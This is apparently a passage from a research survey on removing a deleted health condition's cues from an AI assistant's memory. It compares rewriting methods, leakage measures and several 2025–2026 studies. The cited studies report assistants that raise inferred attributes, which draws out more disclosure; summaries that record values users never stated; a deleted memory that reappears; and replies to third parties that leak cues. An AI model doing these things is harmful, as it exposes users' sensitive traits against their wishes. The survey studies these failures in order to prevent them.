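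6. **Report refusals both ways.** The results appear once without them and once with each refusal counted as no information.

Comparison with the second user, the copy without the disclosure, works like the paired assistants in AfterDeleteBench and shows whether the disclosure left anything behind. But this user also has diabetes and wants a hotel fridge, so an assistant that left R1 to R4 untouched could pass that comparison perfectly. Only comparison with the third user, who does not have diabetes, shows whether the surviving cues still reveal the condition.

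The third user should be like the original user in things that diabetes doesn't affect. If the tester requires someone who also carries juice on runs and counts carbohydrates, the match removes the cues that the test should detect.

For each model, the main result would be the share *A* of matched pairs in which it gives the user with diabetes the higher probability of having it. Ties count as half. A perfect rewriter gives *A* = 50%, and the leakage is the distance from that figure in either direction:

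leakage = |*A* − 50%|

This catches an editor like SWAP. The tester should report the worst model's result as well as the average. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 independent pairs and about 3 with 1,000.

That average can miss a few badly exposed people. If the rewriter protects 98% of users perfectly and leaves 2% completely recognisable, *A* rises only to 51%. The tester should therefore also count the users whose condition at least one model infers with high confidence, and compare this with how often the models make an equally confident inference about users without diabetes. Even if no model recognises any of *n* users, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 users.

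The measure is stricter than residual recovery in MemCut because it registers a change in probability even when the model wouldn't commit to an answer, but more lenient because the models have to find the relevant records in the whole store themselves. A tester could run it both with the whole store and with the relevant records already selected. If a model succeeds only with the selected records, later models may succeed with the whole store.

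An assistant can't run this test for each deletion, because it has no matched users to compare. It can make a rougher check without keeping the deleted value. It asks a model for the probability of every condition on a fixed list, once with the rewritten store and once without, and flags any condition whose probability changes sharply. If migraine goes from 10% to 11% and type 1 diabetes from 1% to 30%, the store needs further rewriting, whichever of the two the user deleted.

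## How much usefulness a rewritten text loses

An empty store would pass any test of whether a model can infer a deleted attribute, but it would also be useless. Privacy results for a rewriter therefore mean little without a measure of how useful the rewritten text is. Researchers use several such measures, which can rank the same edits in opposite orders.

### Three measures that can disagree

The easiest measure to compute is similarity to the original wording. A common version, ROUGE-1, counts the words two texts share. If texts of *a* and *b* words have *n* words in common, the score is 2*n* / (*a* + *b*). For a second measure, a person or a language model reads both texts and rates how well the rewrite preserves the meaning. The third is success on a later task, such as reaching the right diagnosis from an edited medical record.

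R3, "asks for carbohydrate counts in recipes", has six words. The table compares four ways to edit it.

| Edited version of R3 | Word overlap | Meaning | Does the user still get carbohydrate counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks for calorie counts in recipes | 0.83 | Changed | No |
| asks for nutrition information in recipes | 0.67 | Broader | Perhaps |
| asks for carbohydrate, protein and fat figures in recipes | 0.67 | Slightly broader | Yes |
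| wants to know how many carbs each dish contains | 0 | The same | Yes |

The version with the most overlap doesn't meet the user's need, while the version with no overlap meets it perfectly but hides nothing. Of the two middle versions, which have the same overlap, only one reliably gets the user a carbohydrate count.

In *Tau-Eval*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2025) tested how well text-similarity measures such as ROUGE predict success on a task. They trained classifiers on unedited texts and then ran them on edited ones. After Gemini 1.5 Flash had removed personal identifiers, a classifier could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones (94.8% correct, compared with 95.2% before). But the score for detecting hate speech fell from 83.0 to 41.6, below the 50 expected from random guessing. The researchers think the model's safety training probably kept it from reproducing the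 hateful language. They also ranked the editors by ROUGE and by task score. The correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.84 for a medical reasoning task but only 0.10 for hate speech.

Ratings of overall meaning can also understate losses. In *RedacBench*, the count of a document's separate facts that survived editing fell faster than a model's rating of the overall meaning. An assistant usually needs one particular fact from its store, so the count is probably the better measure of lost usefulness. The original loop's utility score includes word overlap, so it partly rewards an editor for changing little.

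### Editing with one known task in view

The original loop tells its editing model to change as little as possible, but not what the text is for. Yang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models*, add that information. Their system, RUPTA, has three parts, each a language model:

1. **The privacy evaluator** lists its ten best guesses at the person a text describes. If the right name is on the list, its rank is the privacy score, and the model also names the clues that gave the person away. If the name is missing, the score is 11, the maximum.
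2. **The utility evaluator** receives the text and the person's true occupation, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the text supports that occupation.
3. **The optimizer** sees the earlier versions with their scores. Until the privacy score reaches 11, it makes the clues more general. After that, it tries to raise the utility score without lowering privacy, for example by changing "athlete" back to "tennis player".

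The process runs for at most five rounds. If *p* is the privacy score and *u* the utility score, version *i* is better than version *j* when

*p*(*i*) > *p*(*j*), or *p*(*i*) = *p*(*j*) and *u*(*i*) > *u*(*j*)

No gain in utility can therefore make up for a lower privacy score.

In the later task, a small model trained on unedited text classified people by occupation. The researchers tested this on 239 celebrity biographies, where the editor had to hide the person's identity, and on 207 of the synthetic conversations from *Beyond Memorization*, where it had to hide attributes such as gender and location. All the methods in the table except Azure used GPT-4.

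| Method | Biographies: people identified (%) | Biographies: occupation correct (%) | Conversations: attributes inferred (%) | Conversations: occupation correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 100 | 99.6 | 49.8 | 58.5 |
| Azure | 78.2 | 92.5 | 45.9 | 57.0 |
| IncogniText | 58.1 | 88.3 | 37.6 | 13.5 |
| Original loop | 52.9 | 92.0 | 35.4 | 21.3 |
| RUPTA | 52.7 | 96.0 | 35.8 | 35.8 |

On the conversations, RUPTA hid the attributes about as well as the original loop, but the classifier's accuracy in predicting occupation was 14 points higher. The loop had lowered that accuracy by 37 points, so more than a third of the loss was unnecessary. Some of the remaining loss may come from the classifier, which was trained only on unedited text.

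Three people also rated how well 100 of the biographies kept their meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave Azure 3.23, the original loop 3.78 and RUPTA 3.96. They rated Azure clearly lower than the loop, although the classifier did equally well on both, presumably because rows of asterisks bother a human reader more than a classifier looking for an occupation.

Most of the privacy gain comes in the first round. With Llama 3 70B as the optimizer, that round reduced the share of people identified from 100% to 67.3% and lowered accuracy on occupations by 3.4 points. Two more rounds reduced the share only to 64.2% and lowered accuracy by another 1.9 points.

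RUPTA has an advantage over an assistant because it is given the task and the right answer in advance. A memory store has to help with recipes, travel and questions the user hasn't thought of yet. Like IncogniText, RUPTA also requires the true value of whatever it hides.

### A separate instruction for each task

Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, need less information about each text. They search for an editing instruction that suits a whole type of text and can then be reused. The search begins with a single sentence asking for an anonymized version and continues as follows:

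1. A model small enough to run locally edits some example texts using the current instruction.
2. A program scores the results for privacy and utility.
3. The same model reads the scores and its own edits, and proposes a better instruction.
4. The program keeps an instruction if no other one beats it on both scores, and the process repeats.

When progress stalls, the program supplements the scores with explanations of what went wrong. Each search uses 222 example texts and at most 1,500 model calls. It produces several instructions that balance privacy and utility differently, so an operator can choose among them.

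The table shows privacy and utility scores out of 100 for the five types of text. Higher is better for both. The first two columns of scores come from the open model Qwen3-30B, and the last comes from the original loop with the much larger GPT-5.

| Texts | To hide | To keep | First instruction | Best instruction found | Original loop, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | identity | occupation | 64.0 / 100 | 65.5 / 100 | 78.0 / 92.1 |
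| Invented Reddit posts | personal attributes | original wording | 12.6 / 92.4 | 22.5 / 94.4 | 64.0 / 57.6 |
| Court rulings | marked phrases | overall meaning | 36.2 / 54.0 | 92.3 / 56.2 | 59.9 / 42.5 |
| ChatGPT prompts | names, addresses and similar details | quality of the reply | 82.3 / 72.1 | 98.0 / 79.3 | 94.2 / 46.0 |
| Medical exam questions | writing style | correct diagnosis | 3.5 / 58.6 | 24.6 / 45.9 | 24.4 / 45.8 |

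The ChatGPT prompts are the closest to an assistant's chat log. On these prompts, the new instruction hid more than the loop did and led to much better replies, so most of the usefulness lost with the loop was avoidable. But the details to hide were explicit, and explicit details are the easiest to remove without harming a request.

Only the Reddit posts in the table test the inference of unstated attributes, and the result is much weaker. After the posts were edited with the best instruction, a model could still infer the attribute more than three quarters of the time. One reason is that the search maximizes the average of the scores for privacy and preserved wording, so a high score for wording can make up for poor privacy. An editor that changed nothing would average at least 50, compared with 58 for the best instruction and 61 for the loop.

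One of these posts shows how a rewrite can lose wording without gaining any privacy. A student writes about charity shops and about cooking on Sundays to save time on "uni days", a phrase that reveals their education. Qwen changed the phrase to "weekdays" and left nearly everything else alone. The word overlap was 0.87, and the inferring model no longer got the education right. Mistral Small rephrased the whole post, which lowered the overlap to 0.52, but it wrote "academic days", and the inferring model still got the education right. The same happened when Gemma 3 wrote "school days".

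Under the instruction for medical questions, the editor generalizes age, gender and location but keeps every fact that a doctor needs for the diagnosis. This would be wrong for the user with diabetes, because those facts are the cues in R1 to R4.

### Keeping what a message is for

The intent-based method of Shen and colleagues infers a text's purpose from the text. A model first weighs five purposes: expressing oneself, socializing, presenting professional skills, sharing information and disclosing something sensitive. For each attribute, it then quotes the phrases that reveal it and explains the inference step by step. The editing model changes only these phrases, within the limit that the purpose sets for each attribute. This takes a single pass, while the original loop uses 2.8 times as many tokens.

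In one example, an engineer in Oslo describes a picnic with brown cheese, a Norwegian speciality, and jokes about an old laptop. The original loop shortened brown cheese to "cheese" and changed "my old laptop" to "an old device", which made the joke less funny for little obvious gain in privacy. The intent-based method produced "our favorite cheese" and "my unreliable laptop".

The method has five levels of protection, which from lightest to strictest are L0, L1, L2, L3 and BAN. With every model tested, inference accuracy fell and utility gradually declined as the level rose. The researchers favour L1 and L2, which kept utility fairly high while making inference substantially harder. But their instruction to the editing model reverses the order, describing L0 as "fully general" and L3 as "fine-grained", so it's unclear what the model did at the levels in between.

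In the main test, on the synthetic conversations, the method had a high utility score of 0.92 but gave almost no protection for income, which was inferred correctly about 74% of the time both before and after rewriting. Correct inferences of location fell from 59.3% to 9.8%, and those of occupation fell from 57.4% to 20.4%.

The test also favours the method because the researchers removed texts whose purpose was unclear and told the editing model to keep word overlap high, which is part of the utility score. Still, ten people who didn't know which method had produced each text rated its texts higher than the original loop's for preserving meaning and purpose (7.5 against 6.7 out of 10) and about equal for privacy.

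People write a post for a purpose, but the value of a stored record depends on later requests. R3 is harder for this method than R1 because the purpose of R3 is to get carbohydrate counts, and an editor that protects that purpose would leave the cue in place.

### A gateway that edits messages before they are sent

Grötzner and Tippe (2026), in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, measured usefulness by the assistant's replies. Their gateway edits each message before it reaches the company running the assistant. A model in the gateway follows a rulebook based on European privacy law and German trade secret law. It checks whether someone with access to public records could narrow the message down to fewer than five people or organizations. If so, it drops details the request doesn't need, replaces others with consistent fictional ones or broader terms, and blanks out the rest as a last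 resort.

The gateway should run on the user's own equipment, but the small models the researchers tried, with up to 12 billion parameters, weren't capable enough. They instead tested the gateway with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 127 prompts. It neutralized 98–100% of the sensitive information that was stated directly. The table compares its results with those of Microsoft's Presidio for information that only the context revealed.

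| Information revealed by context | Cases | Gateway (%) | Presidio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that together identify a person | 25 | 86.6 | 15.6 |
| Health, religion and similar | 10 | 95.0 | 20.0 |
| Trade secrets | 13 | 89.9 | 3.1 |

The gap is large enough to be convincing despite the small numbers. In the 27 prompts written to be especially difficult, the rate for identifying details was 81.6%. But the gateway is designed to hide who the user is, and to let a medical condition through if nobody can tell whose it is. It could therefore count "type 1 diabetes" as safe even when the user is logged in to their own account.

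Grötzner and Tippe also state that protection improves with the length of the model's reasoning, and cite a correlation of 0.985. But that correlation is between the length of the reasoning and the time it took, so it shows only that longer reasoning is slower. The model reasoned about twice as long on the difficult prompts as on the easier ones, yet protected them less well. Longer reasoning may still help, but the study provides no direct evidence that it does.

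To measure usefulness, two people compared the assistant's replies to the original and edited prompts, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers had planned to use a model as the judge, but decided against it partly because swapping the order of the replies raised its agreement with a human on whether a reply had lost critical information from 0.66 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect. The human raters found a severe loss in 18.1% of replies after the gateway's edits and a moderate loss in 15.0%. With Presidio, they found a severe loss in 22.0% and a moderate loss in 20.5%.

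Many of these losses did not improve privacy. The set included 75 ordinary prompts from public collections, with only one sensitive item among them, yet 12 of the replies showed a severe loss of usefulness. Some of this may be due to chance, since an assistant can give different answers to the same question. The gateway also edited text that needed no protection. When a user asked how to copy a well-known public code repository, the gateway replaced the repository's name with "a public repository", so the assistant could no longer give the exact commands.

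### Whether privacy and usefulness exclude each other

Grötzner and Tippe argue that some loss of usefulness is inevitable, because a rewrite can't provide both strong privacy and high usefulness when a task depends on the same details that make the text sensitive. They call this the semantic coupling limit. Their main example is a user who can't activate a photo editing program and gives its name, a licence key and an error code. The gateway replaced the program's name with an invented one, which made the error code meaningless because it belonged to the original program.

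This example doesn't establish a limit, because the gateway could have removed the licence key and kept the program's name and the code. Most software has many users, so naming a program rarely identifies anyone. Another of their cases is more persuasive. A user wanted career advice that depended on a paper they had published in a narrow field. The paper could identify them, but without it the advice would have been about something else.

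*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a search that can show whether a loss of usefulness is necessary. It starts with the least revealing version of a prompt, adds information back gradually, and stops at the first version that gets a good enough reply. The study found that prompts could reveal far less than they typically do and still get replies of the required quality. Because the search needs a known request, an assistant could run it on typical requests but not on every future one.

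### When the cue is also the service

R3 tests the coupling limit because the carbohydrate counts are both the cue that allows the inference and the service the user wants. If the assistant adds them to every recipe without being asked, the store must contain something that prompts it to, and anyone with a copy of the store can read it.

The limit can be stated exactly. Suppose that no possible version of the store is more than *r* times as common among users with diabetes as among users without it. Let *a* be the share of users with diabetes who get carbohydrate counts without asking, and *b* the share of other users who do. The assistant can base this choice only on the store, so

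*a* ≤ *r* × *b*

If *r* is 3 and 90% of users with diabetes get the counts, at least 30% of the others must get them too. If the store reveals nothing, *r* is 1, and users with diabetes can't be more likely to get the counts than anyone else.

The next table applies this to R3 with invented likelihood ratios, for the case where the rewriter has removed the cues from the other records.

| What happens to R3 | Ratio | Probability of diabetes | Cost |
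|---|---|---|---|
| Stays as it is | 8 | 7% | None |
| Becomes "carbohydrate, protein and fat figures" | 3 | 3% | Two extra figures in each recipe |
| Deleted, and the user asks each time | 1 at first | 1% at first | Effort, and a new cue in the chat log with each request |
| Deleted, and every user gets nutrition figures | 1 | 1% | Figures that many other users don't want |

Privacy and usefulness are therefore compatible for R3. The last option gives the user exact carbohydrate counts from a store that reveals nothing, because the assistant no longer has to treat this user differently. But only the company that runs the assistant can choose this option, and it suits services that are harmless and easy to provide to everyone, not ones like adding spare insulin to a packing list.

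A rewriter that can't change the assistant's defaults can still use the second option, which keeps the service and lowers the ratio. It can also leave R3 alone and edit the other records more heavily. R1 loses little when it becomes "wants a fridge in every hotel room", and replacing a yearly eye examination with a yearly check-up makes scheduling only slightly harder. Carbohydrate counts have no such substitute, so it makes sense to give up precision in other records first. This works when only one or two records must keep their exact wording. If the user needed the exact wording of all four, their combined ratio would make diabetes obvious again.

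Writing style can also be both useful to the assistant and revealing about the user. A user who wants e-mails drafted in their own voice needs the assistant to keep examples of it, and those examples may reveal their age or education. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) measures the usefulness lost by removing style by comparing human-written text with text that a model writes from original and from anonymized conversations.

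Better editing can't preserve help that is useful only because the user has diabetes, such as a warning about fasting or a reminder to pack insulin. To give this help reliably, the assistant must be able to tell that the user has the condition, which is what the user asked it to forget. For services like R3, the user may not realize that deleting the condition puts them at risk. Grötzner and Tippe suggest asking the user before making an edit that would ruin a request, and an assistant could likewise ask whether to keep the carbohydrate counts. It shouldn't save the question or the answer, for the same reason it shouldn't save a deletion request.

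## Rewriting memory inside a working assistant

Earlier tests of rewriters used texts that did not change after editing, but an assistant's store keeps growing. The assistant reads the store before it answers, the user reacts to the answer, and the assistant saves the exchange. A rewritten record can therefore affect what the user reveals next. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, tested rewriting under these conditions and compared it with telling the assistant to keep personal attributes out of its replies.

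### Eighty sessions with 300 simulated users

Each simulated user had 24 attributes, all copied from one respondent to the US Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey. Eight of the attributes closely follow the list in *Beyond Memorization*. The other 16 include citizenship, race, disability, health insurance and household size, but no health condition. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and the assistant was one of four models: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B or DeepSeek V4-Flash.

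Every user had 80 sessions, each about a different everyday request and up to ten turns long. After each session, the assistant's model summarized what the user had said and added the summary to the store. With memory on, the assistant read all earlier summaries before answering. With memory off, it read none, but the model still added new ones to the store. The requests were the same in both cases, so the two stores could differ only because the conversations went differently.

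After every fifth session, the assistant's own model read the whole store and chose a value for each attribute from a list. It could also answer "undetermined", which counted as wrong. The lists had between 2 values (for disability, for example) and 234 (for location). Leakage is a weighted share of correct answers, averaged over the users:

leakage = average of Σ *w*ₐ × (1 if attribute *a* is right, 0 if it is wrong)

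The weights *w*ₐ add up to 1. Overlapping attributes, such as personal and household income, get smaller weights so that one fact doesn't count twice. If two attributes determined each other completely, each would get half the weight of an independent one.

This measure includes lucky guesses. Kaneko and colleagues show the baseline, which always guesses the most common value, only as a line in their charts, and they don't subtract it from the leakage. Sex, disability and health insurance have two possible values each, so guessing must account for part of every figure. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the absolute levels.

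Claude Sonnet 5 also rated the assistant's replies on two five-point scales, helpfulness and coherence. Helpfulness is how well a reply serves the current request, and coherence is how well it fits what the user said in earlier sessions. A reply scores 5 for coherence if it builds on that history and 2 if it asks again for something the user has already explained. The model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.67 for helpfulness and 0.64 for coherence, so small differences on either scale mean little.

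By the last session, leakage across the models was 56–65% with memory and 50–57% without it, with a gap of 5 to 8 points for each model. Early on, the stores with memory sometimes leaked less, because users who didn't have to repeat themselves wrote fewer words. These users also wrote fewer words over the whole run, so the later gap comes from what they said rather than how much.

### How a cue becomes a recorded fact

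Kaneko and colleagues trace the gap to a loop. In one of their conversations, a user mentions changing shifts. The assistant takes shift work for granted in a later session, and the user agrees and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary. For the user who deleted their diabetes, the loop might run as follows:

1. The store still contains R3, the request for carbohydrate counts.
2. The user asks for a dinner recipe, and the assistant adds the carbohydrates "so you can work out your insulin".
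3. The user replies, "Great, that makes the dose easy."
4. The new summary records that the user takes insulin.

Nobody attacked the assistant or asked about diabetes, but the store now states something that it previously only hinted at.

Several comparisons support this explanation. In the first session, when the memory was still empty, users stated an attribute's value in about 14% of their messages whether memory was on or off. The rates also matched in the opening messages of later sessions, before the assistant had replied. After it replied, users stated a value in 18.5% of messages with memory and 12.1% without. With memory on, the assistant brought up a value that it could only have known from an earlier session in 38% of its replies.

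Memory mostly led users to state values they had previously only hinted at. They did this 1.5 times per 100 messages with memory, compared with 0.7 times without. For values they had never hinted at, the rates were nearly equal (0.6 with memory and 0.5 without). This is a problem for rewriting because replacing cues with vaguer ones still leaves hints in the store.

The loop can continue without the user confirming anything. When a reply mentioned an attribute, users affirmed the value 28% of the time, corrected it 5% of the time, and otherwise nearly always didn't comment on it. The summarizing model had instructions to record only what the user said, yet some summaries included values that only the assistant had mentioned.

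To test whether the loop reinforces itself, the researchers continued the conversations from session 40 for ten more sessions, while another model removed every mention of some randomly chosen attributes from the assistant's replies. If a mention affected only the user's next message, this should have prevented about 9 first-time statements per 1,000 attributes. It prevented 21, lowering the number from 58 to 37. Each mention therefore also makes later mentions more likely, and those prompt further disclosures.

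A small pilot suggests that real people react similarly. Eight adults each had 30 sessions with DeepSeek V4-Flash about matters in their own lives. They were told not to state any of eight attributes, and memory alternated between on and off every five sessions. At the end, the model could correctly infer between three and six of the eight attributes for each person. Across all participants, the model's first correct inference of an attribute came in a session with memory 31 times and in a session without it 7 times. For seven of the eight people, the model correctly inferred at least one attribute that they didn't remember stating. They didn't comment on 80% of the assistant's mentions. Eight people are too few to establish the size of the effect, but its direction was the same for all eight.

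### What a refusal reveals

A user could try to stop the loop by declining to discuss the attribute. Kaneko and colleagues examined this by instructing simulated users not to state or confirm any attribute, and a filter blocked most messages that did. For five attributes, they decided in advance which values were sensitive. The table compares users who had a sensitive value with users who didn't.

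| Sensitive value | Refused, if they had it (%) | Refused, if they didn't (%) | Inferred correctly if they had it, without → after a refusal (%) | Inferred correctly if they didn't, without → after a refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No health insurance | 21 | 7 | 27 → 41 | 90 → 71 |
| Not a citizen | 24 | 5 | 23 → 39 | 94 → 80 |
| Disability | 18 | 6 | 29 → 38 | 86 → 74 |
| Unemployed | 15 | 6 | 24 → 31 | 91 → 83 |
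| Lowest two income bands | 12 | 5 | 33 → 37 | 75 → 68 |

After a refusal, the model's next guess was more often the sensitive value, whether or not the person had it. A refusal is therefore a cue, and its likelihood ratio for disability, calculated from the table, is 18 / 6 = 3. If a refusal to discuss health had the same ratio for diabetes, it would raise a 1% probability only to about 3%. But if two cues with ratios of 8 each had already raised the probability to 39%, the refusal would raise it to 66%.

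These figures are only associations, because the simulated users chose when to refuse. They also reflect what Claude Sonnet 5 treats as sensitive, which may differ from what people want to keep private. The direction of the association is still plausible, because people with something to hide have more reason to refuse.

Correcting a wrong guess is also unsafe, because the correction states the true value. In the filtered runs, users corrected only 3% of the wrong values that the assistant brought up from earlier sessions, and the inferring model chose 52% of these wrong values again at the next check.

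### Rewriting compared with an instruction about replies

The researchers tried to weaken the loop at three points. Two of the interventions rewrote text using Staab and colleagues' method, which repeatedly infers personal attributes from a text and edits the text to hide them. Both targeted all 24 attributes. One rewrote each user message before the assistant saw it. The other left the conversation unchanged and rewrote each summary before it was saved to memory.

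The third remedy left the stored text unchanged and added an instruction telling the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm any of the attributes unless the user raised that attribute in the current conversation. The assistant could still use what the user had asked for, tried or preferred before.

The table also includes two filters that block a simulated user's message and make the user write another. The mild filter blocks messages that state an attribute. The strict filter also blocks messages that hint at an attribute, but it has access to the true values, so no real product could use it. All figures are averages over Qwen and DeepSeek.

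| Condition | Leakage (%) | Helpfulness | Coherence | Replies that mention an attribute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 31 |
| Memory | 58 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 54 |
| Memory, user messages rewritten | 49 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 35 |
| Memory, summaries rewritten | 51 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39 |
| Memory, instruction about replies | 53 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12 |
| Memory, mild filter | 53 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 44 |
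| Memory, strict filter | 47 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 32 |

Memory raised coherence by 1.3 points, from 3.2 to 4.5. Rewriting the summaries kept 0.3 of that gain and rewriting the messages kept 0.1, while the instruction kept 1.0. Rewriting lowers coherence because the details that reveal an attribute are often the ones a later reply needs. If "my two kids start school in Oakland" becomes "a family matter", the assistant has to ask about the children and the city again. Rewriting the summaries reduces helpfulness less than rewriting the messages does, because the assistant still sees the current request in full.

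Kaneko and colleagues conclude that the assistant's reply is the best place to intervene. That conclusion follows if continuity matters as much as privacy, but both kinds of rewriting leaked less than the instruction did. Someone who cares only about what a thief could learn from the store would rewrite the user's messages instead.

Neither kind of rewriting lowered leakage by more than 9 points, far less than the same method achieved on Reddit posts. Guessing must explain part of this, since even the strict filter left leakage at 47%, probably close to what a model can achieve here with few useful cues. Another likely reason is that the rewriter handled one message or summary at a time, while the inferring model read all 80 summaries together.

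### Stronger inferring models and other kinds of memory

The leakage figures above come from the assistant's own model with reasoning switched off, but someone who obtained the store could use a better model. The researchers therefore gave the final stores to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, both with reasoning switched on.

| Store | Own model (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Kimi K3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
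| Qwen, no memory | 50 | 56 | 53 |
| Qwen, memory | 56 | 64 | 62 |
| Qwen, memory with instruction | 51 | 56 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, no memory | 55 | 60 | 59 |
| DeepSeek, memory | 60 | 67 | 66 |
| DeepSeek, memory with instruction | 55 | 60 | 60 |

The stronger models inferred more from every store, but the instruction still reduced leakage to about the no-memory level in three of the four comparisons. With Kimi K3 and the Qwen stores, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers didn't test the stronger models on the rewritten stores, so the 49% and 51% for rewriting are less certain.

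The main experiment used the simplest kind of memory, in which the assistant reads every summary. The next table adds results for Mem0, a memory program that updates and deletes individual facts, and for a design that looks up the five most relevant summaries for each message. Mistral Small 4 simulated the users in these tests, so the leakage levels differ from those above. Each cell gives leakage for Qwen first, then DeepSeek.

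| Memory design | No memory (%) | Memory (%) | Memory with instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 51 / 58 | 62 / 66 | 52 / 57 |
| Mem0 | 48 / 53 | 58 / 63 | 50 / 55 |
| Five most relevant summaries | 51 / 58 | 57 / 61 | 51 / 56 |

The loop occurs in all three designs. It is weakest when the assistant looks up only a few summaries, because it has fewer old values to bring up. The instruction lowered helpfulness and coherence by at most 0.1 in each design. The researchers tested only the instruction in these designs, so it is unknown how well rewriting works with Mem0 or retrieval.

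### No direct test of rewriting after a deletion

The experiment differs from a deletion request in two ways. It rewrites text as it arrives, before any cues have built up in the store, and it is meant to hide all 24 attributes at once. A user who asks an assistant to forget one health condition already has a store full of cues and wants to keep everything else.

Hiding one attribute should reduce continuity much less, because the assistant could still remember the user's city, job and children. The coherence scale also gives an assistant a lower score for asking again about something the user has told it, even though asking again is the right behaviour after a deletion. However, cleaning an existing memory store is harder than screening new text.

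No published experiment appears to have rewritten the cues that survive a deletion and then measured leakage and usefulness. MemCut comes close but only deletes records. Saleh and colleagues list deletion by meaning and secrets in ordinary language among the problems their benchmark leaves open. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) name verifying withdrawn information as a research priority in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, a survey of 180 sources published up to 10 November 2026.

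The closest evidence comes from A-MEM, a memory system that Xie and colleagues tested on requests to forget. A-MEM can't delete notes, but it can rewrite related ones when a new message arrives. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it passed 33.0% of the direct questions about facts it should have forgotten, compared with 8.5% for Mem0. But it passed only 59.3% of the questions about unrelated facts, compared with 80.0% for Mem0. A-MEM's rewriting wasn't designed to remove cues, so the result shows only that overwriting a note can make an assistant forget some facts and damage others.

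The same benchmark has 13 requests to forget something the user never stated, such as how long they have lived in their home. A system can pass these by deleting the facts that support the conclusion, or by keeping them and refusing to draw it, so a pass doesn't show whether those facts are still stored.

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to rewriting, but deals only with copies of the deleted record. It compares three ways of treating a summary that still repeats the record after deletion: rewriting it from cleaned input, removing it, and replacing it with a redaction marker. All three eliminated the measured leakage, but none would affect a separate cue such as R1.

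Rewriting a saved memory can also fail because the assistant recreates the original. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) reports a test in which an itinerary entry was deleted from a personal agent's memory and confirmed gone from the database. After 11 idle minutes, an entry reappeared because the conversation it came from was still available. If a rewriter changed R1 in the saved memories but left the original chat alone, "for medicine" could return in the same way. To prevent this, the rewriter has to edit the chats too, or the assistant has to stop extracting memories from them.

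Users can't do all of this themselves. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026, using invented users with unusual attribute values that the models couldn't know from elsewhere. The memory visible to users revealed about 20% less than the assistants had stored. Deleting everything greatly reduced what the assistants revealed, but all five still gave away some attributes. A user who edits only the visible memories would therefore miss part of the store, which only the provider can reach.

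### Replies that reveal an attribute to other people

Assistants increasingly write to other people on the user's behalf, and those people can infer sensitive attributes from the messages. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *InferPriv*. They invented ten people with 27 memories each, then added three records that point to one of ten attributes, including type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, Islam and low income. The assistant had to answer a routine message, such as a question from a hotel coordinator or a colleague planning a dinner.

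In one case, a woman with diabetes was going to a conference in Chicago, and the coordinator asked whether the hotel should know anything. GPT-6.1 Sol's reply didn't name diabetes, but it included a request for a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin. A second model, which saw only the reply, named diabetes as its first guess. With the three diabetes records removed from the assistant's memory, the second model guessed only a vegetarian diet.

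The test counts only tasks that the assistant can complete without using the sensitive records. For each case, the assistant wrote five replies, and GPT-5.6 Luna made up to three guesses at the personal attribute from each reply. The case counts as a leak if any of these guesses is right. To account for guesses that would be right anyway, the researchers then subtract the leak rate for the same person without the sensitive records. A single reply would leak less often than these figures suggest.

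The privacy prompt in the table tells the assistant not to overshare sensitive information and to include only the personal details the recipient needs.

| Assistant | Named the attribute, ordinary prompt (%) | Named it, privacy prompt (%) | Attribute inferred, ordinary prompt (%) | Attribute inferred, privacy prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 26.1 | 16.2 |
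| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0 | 2.9 | 55.7 | 27.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2 | 14.7 | 61.3 | 37.4 |

With the privacy prompt, most of the assistants almost never named the attribute, but many of the cues remained. The share of replies that met all the user's real constraints fell by only 2.3 percentage points at most. Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer made little difference. With the privacy prompt, the attribute was inferred in 29.4% of cases at low effort and 28.6% at high effort.

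Huang and colleagues also removed only the attribute's name from the records, which resembles an ordinary deletion. For example, a tax record no longer mentioned type 1 diabetes but still listed insulin and a glucose monitor. With the privacy prompt, the inferred share stayed at 25%. The share was lower, at 17.8%, when the memory contained only a statement such as "The person has type 1 diabetes". Practical details apparently give the assistant more to pass on than the diagnosis does. However, insulin is a much stronger cue than anything in R1 to R4, so a store with only those records would probably leak less.

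The paper suggests two remedies but tests neither. One is a separate model that rewrites each reply before it is sent, removing requests the task doesn't need. The other is to show the assistant only the memories the task requires. A request can often meet the user's need without the revealing part, such as asking for a fridge without mentioning medicine. Rewriting R1 to "wants a fridge in every hotel room" would also keep the reason out of the reply, because the assistant would no longer have it to pass on.

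### Limiting replies or cleaning the store

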